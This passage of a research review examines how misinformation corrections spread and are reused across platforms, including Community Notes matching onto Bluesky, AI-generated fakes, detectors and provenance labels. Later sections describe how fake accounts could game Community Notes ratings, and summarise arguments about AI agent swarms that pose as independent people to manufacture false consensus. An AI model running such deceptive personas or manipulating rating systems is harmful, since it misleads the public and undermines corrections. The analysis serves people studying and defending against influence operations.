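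Studies of real posts have had conflicting results. Stöckel and colleagues cite two in which users sometimes reposted tweets debunking a falsehood more often than the original, but in the 2022 midterm data, very few posts about the rumours linked to a fact-check. These studies cannot separate people's willingness to share a correction from their chance of seeing one, so a fact-check that gets few reposts may be dull or may have reached hardly anyone.

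People who spread a falsehood are best placed to pass on its correction, since they can reach many of the same followers. But in another study that Stöckel and colleagues cite, more than 78 per cent of users neither deleted nor clarified their false post after someone debunked it.

Pennycook and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that people do not always prefer to share false stories over true ones. Without labels, their participants were willing to share 40.9 per cent of true headlines and 29.8 per cent of false ones. A "TRUE" stamp raised sharing of true headlines to 46.0 per cent. But these were ordinary political news stories, and people may be less tempted to share a story about a courthouse full of undamaged ballots than one about a politician.

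A direct test would show some people only the false story, some only the correction and some both, then record which messages each group passed on. It would also have to distinguish types of sharing, since some people may repost a post with a note attached to pass on the note.

### Seeing a correction on several platforms

There is even less evidence on whether a correction works better when people see it on more than one platform. Stöckel and colleagues mention a suggestion from earlier research that repeated exposure on different platforms could create pressure to conform, but they did not test this.

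The experiments give limited support to the idea that repeated corrections work better. Several corrective comments beneath a post did not work significantly better than one. If conformity were responsible for the comments' effect, they should have had a stronger effect on people who are easily influenced by others, but they did not do so consistently. However, participants read these comments together. When people see corrections days apart on different platforms, such as a note on Facebook and then a video on TikTok, the second could remind them of the first, or seem more credible because it came from a separate source.

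A second platform could also help by reaching more people. If a correction reaches 30 per cent of a story's audience on Facebook and, independently, 30 per cent of the same audience on TikTok, 51 per cent will see it at least once. This gain does not depend on whether seeing the correction twice is more persuasive. To measure whether using a second platform makes the correction more persuasive, researchers would have to compare people who saw it twice on one platform with people who saw it once on each of two.

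### From survey answers to real sharing

Many experiments ensure that participants have a chance to read the correction. Bode, Vraga and Tully kept participants on the page for at least 15 seconds, and Altay and colleagues asked for a rating of every post. On a phone, many people would scroll past both the falsehood and the correction. These experiments therefore estimate a correction's effect on people who notice it, which is probably larger than its average effect on everyone who has it appear on their screen.

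Asking participants whether a post is accurate can also change whether they say they would share it, because the question reminds even those who see no correction to consider whether the post is true. This may make the uncorrected group more careful than usual and hide part of a correction's effect on sharing. Pennycook and colleagues avoided this problem in their main sharing experiment by asking only whether participants would share each headline.

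Saying you would consider sharing something is also much easier than sharing it. Participants in that experiment said they would consider sharing three in ten false headlines, while the posts with notes that Slaughter and colleagues studied on X got about one repost for every 1,400 views. Pennycook and colleagues cite evidence that headlines people say they would share do get more tweets and retweets, so it is reasonable to rank headlines by survey answers. But that evidence does not show that the "FALSE" stamp, which cut stated sharing by 46 per cent, would cut reposts by as much. Twitter's randomised test of notes, which recorded real likes and retweets, found a smaller cut.

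Few experiments follow people for long. Coppock and colleagues found that the effects of fact-checks on belief persist but weaken over time. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, which followed participants for two weeks, found that warnings helped briefly before partisan bias returned. This fading may matter little for a single post, because most reposts happen within a day or two, but it matters more for a claim that keeps coming back, such as the chain message about a month with five Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays.

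## Reusing one correction on many posts and platforms

When a claim reappears, there is another chance to correct it in time. Once a fact-checker has established that the Ohio warehouse held furniture, a person or program only has to recognise that the next post about burnt ballots makes the same claim. Several systems already reuse corrections this way, but most recognise only copies of the same file or post.

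### Notes that follow a picture or video

On X, contributors who write a note about a post with a picture or video can specify that the note is about the media, not just that post. X then shows the note on other posts with matching media. The company introduced this for images in 2023 and later extended it to videos, Social Media Today reported.

Contributors have to use the option carefully. A note saying that the warehouse held furniture would help readers of most posts with the Ohio photograph, but it would be pointless under the fire department's accurate account of the fire.

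Software can recognise an altered copy by computing a perceptual hash, a short code that barely changes when someone edits a picture slightly or saves it in another format. Hale and colleagues used Facebook's tools of this kind to group the images and videos from Brazil's 2022 election. Their video tool ignored the sound, so it could match a clip even if someone had recorded new commentary over it.

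X's matching misses some copies. According to Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images*, the company said at launch that it would err on the side of precision, which means leaving a copy unmarked when in doubt. In the first weeks of the Israel–Hamas war in 2023, ProPublica found debunked images and videos that had a note on one post but not on others.

### One fact-check on many copies

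Meta's fact-checking partnership reuses corrections on a much larger scale. In an early example from Meta's *Seeing the Truth* (2018), a French fact-checker debunked the claim that pricking a stroke patient's finger can save their life, and Facebook then found more than 1,400 links to that claim on over 20 websites. Meta's *Combatting Misinformation on Instagram* (2019) describes similar matching of images on Instagram.

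In the second half of 2024, Meta used more than 150,000 fact-check articles to label over 27 million items on Facebook in the European Union, according to its *Report March 2025* (2025). That is about 180 items per article, compared with about 23 on Instagram. Nearly half of the people who began to share a labelled item stopped after seeing a warning, but Meta gives no comparison group, so some might have stopped anyway.

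These totals mostly reflect copying. Under the rules in Meta's *How fact-checking works*, which apply outside the United States, the company labels posts that are identical or nearly identical to one a fact-checker has rated. It generally doesn't label posts that make a similar claim in different words, because a small change in wording can make a false claim true. For example, the false claim that a fire destroyed the county's ballots might become true if "ballots" were changed to "old ballot boxes."

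In the Ohio case, Meta's software could therefore label re-uploads of the original post, but probably not the 40 rewritten versions. The rule may also help explain why NewsGuard found labels on only 14 per cent of posts spreading foreign falsehoods it had already identified.

### ClaimReview and Google's decision

ClaimReview is a shared format for describing fact-checks. Fact-checkers add a short piece of code to an article, with standard fields for the claim and the verdict, which any search engine or platform can read. By July 2025 fact-checkers had tagged more than 250,000 articles this way, according to Poynter (2025).

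On 12 June 2025 Google (2025) announced that its search results would no longer use the format. The company dropped six other formats at the same time, saying that none of the seven was commonly used in Search or still gave users much additional value. Google did not change how it ranks pages. A spokesperson told the International Fact-Checking Network that tests had shown no effect on traffic to the fact-checks.

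But traffic is a poor measure of what users lost. Search results used to show the claim and the fact-checker's conclusion, so people could learn that a story was false without opening the article. Google has replaced these with ordinary results that omit the conclusion, as Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* explains. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, has an interest in the matter, but Google itself had told the European Union that users there saw the old results 120 million times in the first half of 2024, according to an article quoted in beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*.

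The format survives because it is open and Google's decision applies only to its own search engine. Some fact-checkers now use it to supply chatbots and other AI applications. But Google has stopped funding some of the work behind it. In 2024, Full Fact received more than £1 million, over a third of its income, from Google or Google-supported funds. This included £92,478 for structured data about fact-checks and £443,482 for its AI fact-checking software. Full Fact later announced that all this funding had ended, Press Gazette reported.

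### Answers on request

Tiplines bring stored fact-checks into private messaging. A WhatsApp user forwards a doubtful message to a fact-checking organisation and receives a fact-check if one exists. The user can then share the fact-check with the group the message came from, which platform labels cannot reach.

In the Brazilian data, the most common false item was a video warning voters that their vote would not count if they pressed "Confirm" too quickly. The tiplines received it 210 times, so one fact-check could have answered all of those requests. But when Hale and colleagues grouped matching items, 78 per cent of the groups contained only one item.

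People also ask questions in ways that make matching difficult. Text messages to the tiplines averaged 637 characters, because many were long forwarded stories. Those sent to the election authority's chatbot averaged 35 and often resembled search queries. The chatbot received the search "ballot fraud" 956 times, and software cannot identify which of several rumours a person means from those two words alone.

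### How software matches a claim

Copy matching can miss posts that are almost identical, as a rumour from the same election shows. Users of Twitter and WhatsApp claimed that in some cities even the dead had voted for Lula, the winning candidate. The earliest tweet that Hale and colleagues found had a Twitter label calling it misleading, but in January 2023 many tweets with almost the same wording still had no label.

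Claim matching tries to find such posts whatever their wording. It usually involves three steps:

1. **Filter.** Software compares each new post with a library of corrections and discards posts that resemble none of them.
2. **Rank.** For each remaining post, it puts the corrections in order of similarity and keeps the best few.
3. **Judge.** A person or a language model decides whether any of these corrects something in the post.

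The first two steps can compare texts by their words or by their meanings. To compare meanings, software turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. "They torched our votes" and "the county's ballots burned" share no words, but should have similar embeddings.

The third step is necessary because a similar post may not need correcting. For example, "Ballots safe after warehouse fire, county confirms" closely resembles the Ohio rumour but already says that the ballots are safe.

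The same steps can work across languages. *MultiMind at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) describes a system that compares posts with fact-checks, both in their original languages and in English translation, then uses a language model to rerank the results. The comparison also includes any text in a post's images.

### Claims from X that recurred on Bluesky

In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) of Stanford University tested whether notes from X would suit posts on Bluesky, another network of mostly short posts. They began with 1,860 pairs of X posts and helpful notes, using posts written between 25 and 31 May 2026. They excluded posts they could no longer retrieve, posts in other languages, notes about the post's author (such as warnings about parody accounts) and notes that depended on a particular image or video. After they merged duplicates and removed a few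 unsuitable cases, 340 claims remained.

They then collected 12.8 million Bluesky posts from 25 May to 7 June and searched them by wording and meaning for 22 to 40 candidate posts per claim. Two of the researchers separately judged all 11,900 pairs of claims and posts, then resolved their disagreements together. They counted a note as applicable if it would help keep a reasonable reader from being misled, even if the post was not strictly false.

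Of the 340 claims, 140 (41.2 per cent) had at least one match on Bluesky. These 140 claims had 916 matches in total, with a median of three and a maximum of 31 per claim.

In 438 cases (47.8 per cent), X already had a helpful note on the claim when the Bluesky post appeared. The other 478 posts came before the note, but the note was ready within a day for two-thirds of them. In 64.2 per cent of these earlier cases, the Bluesky post would have received the note sooner after posting than the original X post did. The median time saved was only about an hour and a half.

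The 41.2 per cent is not an estimate of the share of all false claims on X that also appear on Bluesky. The sample covers one week and includes only English text claims for which contributors had written a successful note. Such claims may be more popular than average, and so more likely to recur. But the searches examined only a few dozen candidates per claim and missed posts from outside the collection period, so some claims counted as unmatched may also have recurred. The results also do not show whether a claim moved from X to Bluesky, from Bluesky to X, or to both from somewhere else.

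The count also depends on judgement. Before discussing their disagreements, one researcher found matches for 127 claims and the other for 145, but they agreed on only 102.

### What the automated system found

Arora and colleagues then built a system to find matches automatically. The table shows how it would narrow down a million Bluesky posts, with costs at OpenAI's September 2026 prices.

| Step | Goes in | Comes out | Cost |
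|---|---|---|---|
| Remove very short posts and those with little shared wording | 1,000,000 posts | About 520,000 posts | Not included |
| Remove posts whose meaning resembles no noted claim | About 520,000 posts | About 10,700 posts | $2.41 |
| Keep the three most similar notes for each post | About 10,700 posts | About 32,100 pairs | Almost nothing |
| Ask a language model whether each note applies | About 32,100 pairs | Posts to receive a note | $148.87 |

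The total is about $151 per million posts, excluding hosting and storage. At that rate, checking the 12.8 million posts in the two-week collection would cost about $1,900. A larger library of notes would probably cost more to use, because more posts would resemble at least one note.

For the last step, the team compared three language models on 300 pairs, half of which were true matches. They chose GPT-5.6 Sol, the most cautious of the three. When it applied a note, it was right 96.0 per cent of the time, but it found only 64.7 per cent of the matches. The smallest model, GPT-5 Nano, found 88.7 per cent of the matches, but it was right only 75.6 per cent of the time when it applied a note.

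The whole system was less precise than that test suggests. The team ran it on nearly 1.8 million Bluesky posts from an earlier period, using 811 notes they had not used to design it. They checked 186 of the English matches it reported and judged 135 correct, a precision of 72.6 per cent. The true figure is plausibly between 66 and 79 per cent.

Precision can fall like this even when the model's error rates stay the same, because true matches are rarer in a real stream of posts. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 candidate pairs are true matches. At the rates from the earlier test, the model would accept about 65 of them, along with 24 of the 900 false ones. Its precision would be 65 out of 89, or 73 per cent.

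The matches were also hard for people to judge. The two researchers initially agreed on only 74.2 per cent of them, though half of their disagreements involved just two notes, and some came from reading errors.

To estimate how many matches the system misses, the team ran it on the 906 Bluesky posts they already knew had an applicable note. It recovered 635, or 70.1 per cent. The filter missed nine, and the language model rejected the other 262.

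This figure probably overstates the share of all matching posts that the system would find. The team found the 906 posts by searching for similar words and meanings, much as the system does, so the system would probably also miss any matching posts that were worded too unusually for the team's searches. If there were 300 such posts and the system missed them all, its recall would be 635 out of 1,206, or 53 per cent. The team also used the 906 posts to set the filter's thresholds, so the filter might lose more than nine in a new sample.

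The team has turned the system into CrossNote, an experimental labelling service for Bluesky. It labels a matching post and publishes the note as a reply, because Bluesky's labels cannot hold an explanation specific to one post. CrossNote does not run continuously or go back to earlier posts when a new note appears. If it recovered 70 per cent of the known matches posted after a note, it would reach about a third of all known matches.

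### Why matches go wrong

Some errors occur because a post doesn't name its subject. In one example, a Bluesky user wrote that "that guy" was only sorry because he had been caught. The language model classified a candidate note about a particular celebrity's apology as applicable, although nothing in the post indicated that it was about that celebrity.

Arora and colleagues suggest asking the model first whether the post and the note concern the same person and event, and only then whether the note corrects the post. The system could also read the conversation around an unclear post, and do nothing if the post was still unclear.

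Other errors occur when a note is reused later. Suppose a post says the temperature in a country is 55°C today, and a note gives measurements closer to 47°C. The note does not correct a later post forecasting 55°C for tomorrow, although the place and number are the same. A note can also become outdated when a court reaches a new decision or a government changes a policy. Nobody routinely updates old notes, so a system that reuses them would have to recheck their sources or retire them after a time.

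The largest gap is the team's deliberate exclusion of notes that depended on a particular image or video. After removing notes about authors, the team had 864 pairs of posts and notes, and it excluded 398 of them (46 per cent) for this reason. The reported precision and recovery therefore leave out almost half of the otherwise suitable notes. Perceptual hashes could help with exact or lightly edited copies, but they would not recognise a different picture used to support the same false story.

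### Whether platforms should share corrections

Reusing notes could help most by reducing delay. In the study by Slaughter and colleagues, notes cut reposts made after they appeared by 46.1 per cent, but cut a post's total reposts by only 11.6 per cent because they appeared late. A reused note that was ready when a post appeared could affect all of its reposts, and if it had the same effect on readers, it would cut total reposts by 46.1 per cent. That figure is optimistic for Bluesky, where CrossNote's explanation appears as a reply that readers may never open.

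Reusing a correction could also save volunteers' time, including on X itself. Contributors submitted 59 per cent more notes on X in the first half of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, but the total number of ratings barely changed, so ratings per note fell by 35 per cent. An approved note applied to another post would not need a second full round of ratings.

But reuse also spreads mistakes. If X's raters approve an inaccurate note, a matching system could spread it from one post to hundreds. Even an accurate note can misrepresent someone when it appears on the wrong post, and at 72.6 per cent precision, more than a quarter of matches would be wrong. Meta's contributors guard against this by voting on whether a note belongs on near-identical posts, though voting takes time.

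Notes on X can also lose their helpful status, and reused copies may stay up after that happens. Any service that had copied such a note would need to notice the change and remove every copy.

Companies have little commercial reason to help a competitor's users. X publishes its notes, and Bluesky allows independent labelling services, so CrossNote needed no agreement between the two companies. Meta releases far less data and matches notes only within each app. A shared format can also lose its main outlet when one company changes its priorities, as happened when Google withdrew from ClaimReview.

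Someone must still write the original correction, and the supply from professionals is shrinking. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted ten new fact-checking projects in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped publishing. Old fact-checks can help correct a recurring rumour about a stroke remedy, but not a new one about last night's election count.

Arora and colleagues also warn that governments or companies could use the same technology to monitor speakers or censor a viewpoint. It could find every post making a true but unwelcome claim as easily as it finds posts repeating a false one. They recommend that larger services notify users whose posts are labelled and let them appeal to a human reviewer.

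Finally, a note that X's raters approved may find less agreement on another platform. In the earlier worked example, the note with a jibe qualified because everyone in the first camp and 30 per cent of the second found it helpful. On a platform where 90 per cent of users belonged to the second camp, only 37 per cent of all users would find it helpful. Readers there might trust the note less, even though its facts would be just as accurate.

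The Stanford researchers judged themselves whether notes applied and did not ask Bluesky users whether the notes were helpful. Carrying notes between countries could be harder still, since the Oversight Board found that notes programmes depend on active contributors and have worked best where civil society is strong. Borrowed notes could help a country with few contributors, but people there would not have taken part in approving them.

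## What AI generation changes about falsehoods and their spread

Reusing a correction works best when a claim keeps returning in a similar form. In the Ohio case, people retold the story in 40 posts of their own. With generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, one person could have published 4,000 versions from hundreds of accounts, along with a realistic video of the ballots burning. Such a campaign would combine four changes, each straining a different part of the correction systems.

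| Change | What it strains most | Existing measurements |
|---|---|---|
| More false claims | Fact-checkers and note writers, who assess claims one at a time | AI's share of posts with notes; counts of AI-written websites |
| More versions of each claim | Claim matching | Hardly any |
| More convincing media | Raters, detection software and provenance labels | Delays before notes; accuracy of detectors |
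| Cheaper accounts | Replies and ratings, which are useful only if they come from independent people | Reports on individual operations |

Counts of what AI produces are easy to find but are a poor measure of what people see. NewsGuard has identified 3,749 websites that publish AI-written articles with little human oversight, up from 49 in an early count. Many of these articles may be harmless filler, and a site may have almost no readers. Data from X's Community Notes are more useful because they show how widely each post spread.

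### AI-generated posts with notes on X

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, examined 82,076 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025 that had a helpful note. They used a language model to read the notes and counted a post as AI-generated if at least one note indicated that it was. By that measure, 6,024 posts (7.3 per cent) were AI-generated.

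| | AI-generated posts | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| With an image | 54.2% | 43.1% |
| With a video | 33.1% | 26.5% |
| About politics | 38.8% | 46.9% |
| About entertainment | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| About health | 3.8% | 11.2% |
| Author's average followers | 596,041 | 881,884 |
| Average age of account | 6.9 years | 8.3 years |

The AI-generated posts got on average 40 per cent more views, 17 per cent more reposts and 48 per cent more likes than other misleading posts. After adjustment for subject, type of media, account size and other characteristics, the differences were 12, 16 and 19 per cent. The accounts that posted them were smaller, but their average of nearly 600,000 followers does not suggest many newly created bots, although a few huge accounts may account for much of that average.

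The method probably misses most AI-written text. A contributor can point out that a photograph has impossible shadows, but has little reason to ask whether a chatbot wrote a false sentence about vaccines. The 7.3 per cent figure therefore mainly measures AI images and videos.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) extends the record to January 2026 and includes posts whose proposed notes never appeared. AI generated 16.3 per cent of the misleading images and 12.8 per cent of the misleading videos. Real images and videos with false descriptions were far more common, at 60.2 and 75.6 per cent respectively. The number of AI images in the data rose from 1,524 in 2023 to 5,520 in 2025, although growth in the notes programme may explain some of the rise.

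AI-generated media were again unusually popular. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the most viral 1 per cent of posts as they were overall, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common. AI-generated media attracted relatively more likes, while falsely described real media attracted relatively more replies and reposts.

Notes on AI videos were proposed later than notes on falsely described videos but met less disagreement. The median time to the first proposed note was 11.3 hours for AI videos and 9.1 hours for falsely described ones. Raters reached a verdict on a note for 36.2 per cent of the posts with AI videos, compared with 29.5 per cent of the posts with falsely described ones. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that raters agree more easily on AI videos because these still contain visible faults. Notes about altered media also seem to work better once they appear,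 since Slaughter and colleagues found that they reduced engagement more.

### What users do not notice

Both studies count only posts that somebody recognised as misleading. A fake that fooled everyone would not appear in the data, and an AI-generated post could be counted as conventional misinformation if its note gave another reason for doubting it. The true share of AI-generated falsehoods could therefore be higher than either study suggests. The data also cannot show that AI fakes are generally unconvincing. Drolsbach and colleagues' language model rated 76.8 per cent of the AI-generated posts as hard to believe, compared with 61.5 per cent of the others, but its input indicated that users had flagged them all.

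This selection can also make AI posts look more viral than they are. Suppose X has 1,000 AI-generated false posts and 1,000 conventional ones. In each group, 900 posts get 1,000 views each and 100 get 100,000 each. Users write notes on half of the popular posts in both groups. Among the less-viewed posts, they write notes on 10 per cent of the conventional ones but only 2 per cent of the AI-generated ones, because few viewers recognise the fakes.

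| Invented case | AI-generated | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| All false posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True average views | 10,900 | 10,900 |
| Little-seen posts with a note | 18 | 90 |
| Popular posts with a note | 50 | 50 |
| Average views of posts with a note | About 74,000 | About 36,000 |

A researcher who saw only the posts with notes would conclude that AI had generated a third of the false posts, when it had generated half. The AI posts would also seem to get twice as many views as the others, although the two groups were equally popular. Adjusting for follower counts would not remove this bias, but having experts check a random sample of posts, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did, would avoid it.

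### When software and people cannot tell

Detection software could find fakes that users miss, but it is often wrong about images posted on social media. Chrysidis and colleagues tested three specialised detectors and three general AI models on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated. The most accurate, GPT-5-mini, classified 69.9 per cent of the images correctly. It detected 55 per cent of the AI images and wrongly labelled 15 per cent of the real ones as AI-generated.

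Those error rates would produce a larger share of false warnings in an ordinary feed, where most images are real. If 100 of 1,000 images were AI-generated, GPT-5-mini would detect 55 of them and wrongly flag about 136 real ones, so about seven in ten of its warnings would be wrong.

The specialised detectors also became less reliable as image generators improved. One of them, RINE, recognised 74.7 per cent of AI images from early 2023 but only 39.3 per cent of those from late 2025. The general models now have newer versions that may do better, but image generators have improved too.

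This matters for notes because contributors increasingly cite AI tools as evidence. Grok accounted for 46.8 per cent of mentions of particular AI systems in notes about images, often through a link to one of its replies. In the test, Grok 4.1 Fast recognised only 52 per cent of AI images and wrongly flagged 21 per cent of real images as AI-generated.

Wrongly identifying a real image as AI-generated can discredit genuine evidence. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, describe how generative AI helps people cast doubt on documented atrocities, beginning with the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. NewsGuard has found that leading detection tools often classify authentic images as fake, which could make such denials seem technically sound. Correcting them requires showing that the image is real, which most labels and notes are not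 designed to do.

### How provenance labels work

With provenance labels, people don't have to guess from a picture's appearance whether AI made it. An AI tool marks the file when it creates it, and when someone uploads the file, the platform reads the mark and displays a label. Different marking methods fail in different circumstances.

| Method | Downloading and uploading again | Screenshot | Other weakness |
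|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials, a digitally signed record in the file | Survives only if every app on the way keeps the record | Lost | Anyone can strip the record out |
| Hidden watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels or sound | Often survives | May survive | Needs the matching detector |
| Visible watermark | Survives unless someone crops or covers it | Survives in the same way | Easy to see and therefore to remove |
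| Uploader's own disclosure | The next uploader must disclose it again | Lost | Depends on honesty |

An AI-generated file gets a label only if the tool marks it, the mark survives until upload, and the platform acts on the mark. If each step succeeds for 70 per cent of the files that reach it, only 34 per cent of AI-generated files will carry a label. Somebody who wants to deceive can also choose a tool that adds no mark. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a picture is real. Readers may still trust unlabelled pictures more, as some did with headlines that had no "FALSE" stamp.

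Chatbots are a poor substitute for labels on AI-generated videos. In a NewsGuard test, three leading chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, failed to recognise videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in 78 to 95 per cent of prompts.

Even a label that stays on the content may not correct the claim. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A misleading AI-generated article influenced participants' reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. A warning about AI-generated information made them trust it less in general, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A disclaimer had no effect either. Debunking the content reduced the article's influence, and combining debunking with the earlier warning eliminated it. These experiments tested an article,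 and a label may do more for a video when the footage is the only evidence for the claim.

### Reworded claims and cheaper accounts

Platforms often find coordinated accounts by looking for repeated wording. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) shows how rewording or translation could defeat this method. The study scored six Telegram channels on variety of vocabulary, bursts of activity, repeated phrases and similarity of meaning. Posts on Rybar, a pro-Russian channel, were very similar in meaning, but the channel ranked last for overall coordination, largely because its Russian posts shared almost no phrases with the English-language channels. The study did not try to identify AI-written text, so it does not measure how often AI is used to exploit this weakness in detection.

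AI can also do the routine work of running accounts. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators with invented American and Chinese immigrant personas asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

Such accounts could do more damage by rating notes than by writing posts. The earlier worked example had 90 raters in the first camp and ten in the second. In each camp, 70 per cent supported the accurate note about the Ohio ballots, which scored 0.50, above the threshold of 0.40. If five fake accounts that had previously voted like the second camp rated this note "not helpful", support in that camp would fall from seven out of ten to seven out of 15, or 47 per cent. The note's score would fall to 0.38, and X would hide it.

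Fake accounts could also push a bad note through, because bridging protects against a large majority in one camp but not against impostors in a small one. If ten fake accounts posed as members of the second camp and approved the note mocking the poster's party, half of that camp would seem to like it, and the note's score would rise from 0.30 to 0.55.

X's safeguards make the real system harder to manipulate than the one in this example. But an operator with cheap accounts could wait the six months until those accounts qualify to contribute.

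### What reached people in 2026

The falsehoods about the Iran war show that false claims can reach a large audience without AI. NewsGuard's figure of hundreds of millions of views for these falsehoods covers every kind, not just AI-generated ones. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026) explains that one video of supposed US strikes combined real footage from Lebanon and Gaza with clips that were AI-generated or otherwise fake. Labelling the whole video "AI-generated" would have been wrong for much of it.

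People also reuse AI fakes as they do old footage. In September 2026, a video of a burning US aircraft carrier circulated as evidence of a new Iranian attack, although it had been online since at least March, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026). Willis (2026) reports in *Trump drops ‘absolutely sickening’ AI troop video* that in November Trump posted an AI-generated video of US soldiers kneeling in prayer on a runway. Lead Stories had identified it as AI-generated in April, when it was on TikTok, but the correction did not prevent Trump from giving it a new audience.

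For the US midterms, NewsGuard's tracker did not count views, so it cannot show whether AI gave the false claims a larger audience.

OpenAI described two operations on 8 October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russian one ran a fake research body in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Its local employees seem not to have known who they were working for, and much of what it published was their own research, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

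OpenAI rated this operation Category 5 for impact, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, though, OpenAI saw the operators using ChatGPT for internal reports rather than campaign material. Some evidence of success comes from what the operators told their superiors, as Huo (2026) recounts in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, and they had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

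The Iranian operation invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). It also used AI to write many social media comments, but these appeared to attract little attention, Antoniuk reports. In both operations, the material that reached an audience relied on employees, editors or news outlets to pass it on.

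A network from China that OpenAI had disrupted earlier depended more on its own accounts. Most of its posts got little or no engagement, and often the only replies and reposts came from other accounts in the network. Part of the network kept posting on X after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts.

Like the notes data, these reports miss some activity. OpenAI can describe only operations it has found, and clumsy networks are easier to find. It also cannot see what operators do with a model running on their own computers.

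### The case that AI accounts could overwhelm corrections

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that the failures of past influence campaigns are a poor guide to what AI-run ones could achieve. When Russia's Internet Research Agency tried to influence Twitter users in 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But its staff had to write posts and manage accounts by hand, which limited how many approaches they could try.

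Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they say. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They could join a community months before an election, discuss its ordinary interests and gain followers. They could then test many versions of a message and spread the ones that worked.

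The main danger in this argument is false consensus. People often judge a claim partly by how many others seem to believe it, which is reasonable if those others formed their opinions independently. If one operator controls 50 apparently unrelated accounts, their agreement should count as no more than one opinion. A fact-check that refutes their claim does not reveal that one operator controls them. Swarms could also harass journalists and others who publish corrections until some of them stop.

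Schroeder and colleagues argue that benign AI swarms could not counter malicious ones, because honest groups cannot use impersonation or emotional manipulation and platforms often reward outrage over careful explanation.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reports no clear sign so far of the most serious version of this threat, fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, though the components are improving quickly and becoming easier to obtain. In experiments by Stöckel and colleagues, extra comments and likes did not noticeably strengthen a correction, which gives some reason to doubt that numbers alone persuade people. But their participants saw the comments in one sitting, whereas a swarm could spend months gaining a community's trust.

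### The case that attention is the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that a larger supply of falsehoods should have little effect. Misinformation was already easy to make and find, yet most people consumed little of it. A small, active minority consumed most of it because they distrusted institutions or were strongly partisan, not because they had special access. AI does not increase the number of such people or the time they have, so most new falsehoods will go unseen or replace others they would have seen.

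They make a similar argument about quality. Photo editing could already produce convincing fakes, and AI can improve reliable news too. Because people see so much more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to change the balance between the two. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies.

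The 2024 elections gave this position its best support. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concludes that politicians' own willingness to mislead mattered far more than AI. It also cites an experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) likewise identifies distribution as the main obstacle for influence operations. *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) warns against treating the absence of a catastrophe in 2024 as a sign of stability.

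### How the attention argument has fared since

Much of the newer evidence supports Simon and colleagues. Real footage with false descriptions is still more common on X than AI fakes, and few people read the mass-produced comments in the Iranian and Chinese operations. CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, which covers another Russian-run fake institute, describes AI as speeding up such campaigns more than transforming them.

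The argument that distribution remains expensive looks weaker. NewsGuard found 73 TikTok accounts that used AI to make thousands of fake videos attacking the British prime minister and government, apparently to earn advertising or other income. The videos drew millions of views. NewsGuard also reported 55 million views for a Russian campaign of AI-fabricated scandals about France. These totals show that operators can find large audiences for AI-generated falsehoods, but they don't show whether anyone changed their mind or what viewers would have watched instead.

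Some of the 2023 argument also depended on the limits of the tools at the time. Simon and colleagues set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots could form relationships with people. AI agents can now keep memories and manage accounts, so AI can help spread falsehoods as well as write them.

Disinformation could reach people through chatbots' answers even if hardly anyone reads the original articles. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites with few visitors, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. In 2025, NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33 per cent of the time.

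A larger number of false claims can make correction harder even if their total views stay the same. Suppose that false claims get a million views a day and fact-checkers can assess ten claims. If ten claims get 100,000 views each, the fact-checkers can cover them all. If AI helps to spread the same million views evenly across 1,000 claims, they can cover only 1 per cent of the views. Attention is rarely so even, and if the ten most popular claims still got half the views, fact-checkers could cover 50 per cent by choosing those ten. The effect of AI on corrections therefore depends on how far it scatters attention across different claims, which cannot be measured by counting AI-generated posts or their total views.

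## Corrections written by AI

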